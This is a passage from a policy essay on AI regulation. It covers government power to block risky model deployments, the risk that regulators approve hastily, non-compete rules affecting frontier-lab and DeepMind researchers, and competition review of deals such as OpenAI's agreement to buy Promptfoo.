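In June, Anthropic called for governments to have the power to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). An official with that power would have less to gain from a launch than a chief executive does, but officials also hurry. Drug regulators approve unusually many drugs in December, and an understaffed AI regulator might do the same. A government that sees itself in a race with China could also waive its own rules for the labs it considers most important.

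### Rules about hiring

Governments could try to regulate the hiring of engineers directly. A ban on non-competes would change little at most frontier labs because California already doesn't enforce them. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a Texas court set the rule aside and the agency dropped its appeal the next year.

A ban on non-competes would matter more in Britain, where DeepMind's researchers could take their knowledge to rivals sooner. Some race models predict that this would make releases safer and others that it would make them more dangerous, and either way a ban wouldn't require any lab to test for longer. A narrower reform has a clearer benefit. If non-competes couldn't stop people from joining a regulator, a university or an independent assessor, a safety researcher who left in protest could start checking the lab's work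 straight away.

Requiring companies to notify officials of licence-and-hire deals would usually delay the deals by about 30 days and might stop a few. But officials couldn't easily make the buyer promise to test its next agent properly, because any conditions they attach to a deal have to address harm to competition.

The main exception is when a lab buys an AI testing company, as OpenAI has agreed to do with Promptfoo. Officials could reasonably ask whether customers who build on other labs' models would still get a good tool, which is an ordinary competition question. The answer also affects safety, because a business that stops trusting its testing software may test less until it finds a replacement.
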